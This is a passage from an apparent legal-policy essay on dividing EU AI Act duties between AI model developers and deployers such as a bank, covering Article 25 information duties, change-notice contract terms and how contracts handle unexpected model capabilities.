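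Giving developers more duties can also backfire. When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the system may not be changed into a high-risk one. Since the 2026 amendment, breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Some providers will probably respond by banning high-risk uses in their terms, which leaves the deployer to do all the work without their help. The Act separately requires suppliers of parts for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, and that duty has no such exception. Schnurr considers it unclear how the two rules fit together.

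A sensible division would have each company test the effects of its own changes and tell the other about those changes. The developer would test new models for dangerous abilities, and the bank would test every new connection. In the hospital example, the vendor would announce its recalibration, and the hospital would check the alarms. This approach can miss risks that appear when nobody has changed anything, such as when customers discover a new way to use an old model, so both companies also need regular reviews and a way to report to each other.

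### What a contract can add

Companies can agree on much of this by contract. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the 2026 amendment expressly added suppliers of AI models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts. Vought likewise encourages federal agencies to document a system's known capabilities and limitations, and to consider contract terms on performance monitoring.

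The most useful term for the Irish bank would be notice of model changes, for example 30 days, with access to both versions during that time. The bank could also ask to stay on a fixed version until its tests are complete, and to return to the old version if they fail. In exchange, it could promise to tell the developer which kinds of tools it connects and to report harmful behaviour within a few days, with customers' details removed.

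These terms have limits. Developers eventually retire old versions, an urgent security fix can't wait 30 days, and a small bank may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act helps somewhat by requiring certain notices in contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions. But those notices concern developments that could harm the supplier's ability to deliver the service as agreed. If a model gains an ability, the supplier can still deliver the service, so it could reasonably think it had nothing to report. Article 25 has the same gap. It requires a provider to disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and an unexpected ability may be neither, although the general duty to supply necessary information could still cover it.

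A clause requiring notice of "emergent capabilities" would not solve this, because the developer might report only jumps in ability between model sizes while the bank expected to hear about anything unintended. The contract could instead list events that both sides can observe: a new model version, a rise of more than ten points on a named test, a new tool, or a confirmed report of a specified kind of harm. No list can cover abilities that neither company has noticed, but the contract can settle in advance who will compensate customers harmed by them and how the two companies will share the cost.
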